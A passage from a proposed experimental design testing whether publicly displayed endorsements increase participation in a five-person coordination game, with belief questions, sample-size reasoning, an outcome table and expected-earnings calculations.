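Everyone would then secretly choose whether to join the project, for real money. Staying out would pay £6. Joining would pay £10 if at least four of the five joined, and nothing otherwise. The researchers would also ask each person three questions:

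- How good is the project? (a first-order belief)
- How many of the other four think it is good? (a second-order belief)
- How many of the other four know that everyone endorsed it? (a second-order belief about the endorsements)

Researchers could pay participants for accurate answers to the last two questions. Questions about deeper levels are hard to follow, but De Freitas and colleagues made them easier by splitting each nested thought into short sentences and varying the verbs ("knows", "understands", "realizes"). Half of the participants should answer the questions before choosing and half afterwards, in case the questions make people think about one another.

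With about 160 people in each version, the test would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 55 and 70 per cent joining, the same difference as between the last two groups in the repeat of the baker experiment. Members of the same group may behave alike, so 40 groups of five in each version would be safer.

Publicity would have passed the test if more people joined in the public version than in the private version with endorsements, and if they were also more likely to think that the others knew about the endorsements. Other results would lead to different conclusions:

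| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The public version changes beliefs about what the others know, but no more people join than with private endorsements | Publicity is unnecessary here, and private messages would protect people better |
| Fewer people join in the public version than with private endorsements | Publicity does harm, perhaps because people dislike being on display |
| More people join in the public version, but their beliefs about the others are no different | Publicity works in some other way, such as social pressure |
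| The public version changes neither beliefs about the others nor the number who join | The screen failed to make the statement public in people's minds, so the test is inconclusive |

The researchers should also compare earnings, because getting more people to join is not always an improvement. If each person joins independently and publicity raises the probability of joining from 20 to 40 per cent, average earnings would fall from £4.85 to £4.32, because more people would join projects that still failed. That would count against publicity even though it had made people more willing to cooperate. Average earnings return to £4.85 when the probability is 55 per cent, and at 70 per cent they reach £6.36, more than the £6 for staying out.

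Another version could test Morris and Shin's concern. The researchers would tell everyone in advance that one project in ten was bad, meaning it paid nothing to anyone who joined. Each person would receive a private clue about the project's quality that was right 80 per cent of the time. If people in the public version ignored discouraging clues more often than people who learned of the endorsements privately, and lost more on bad projects than they gained on good ones, the mediator should collect the clues and include them in its public statement.
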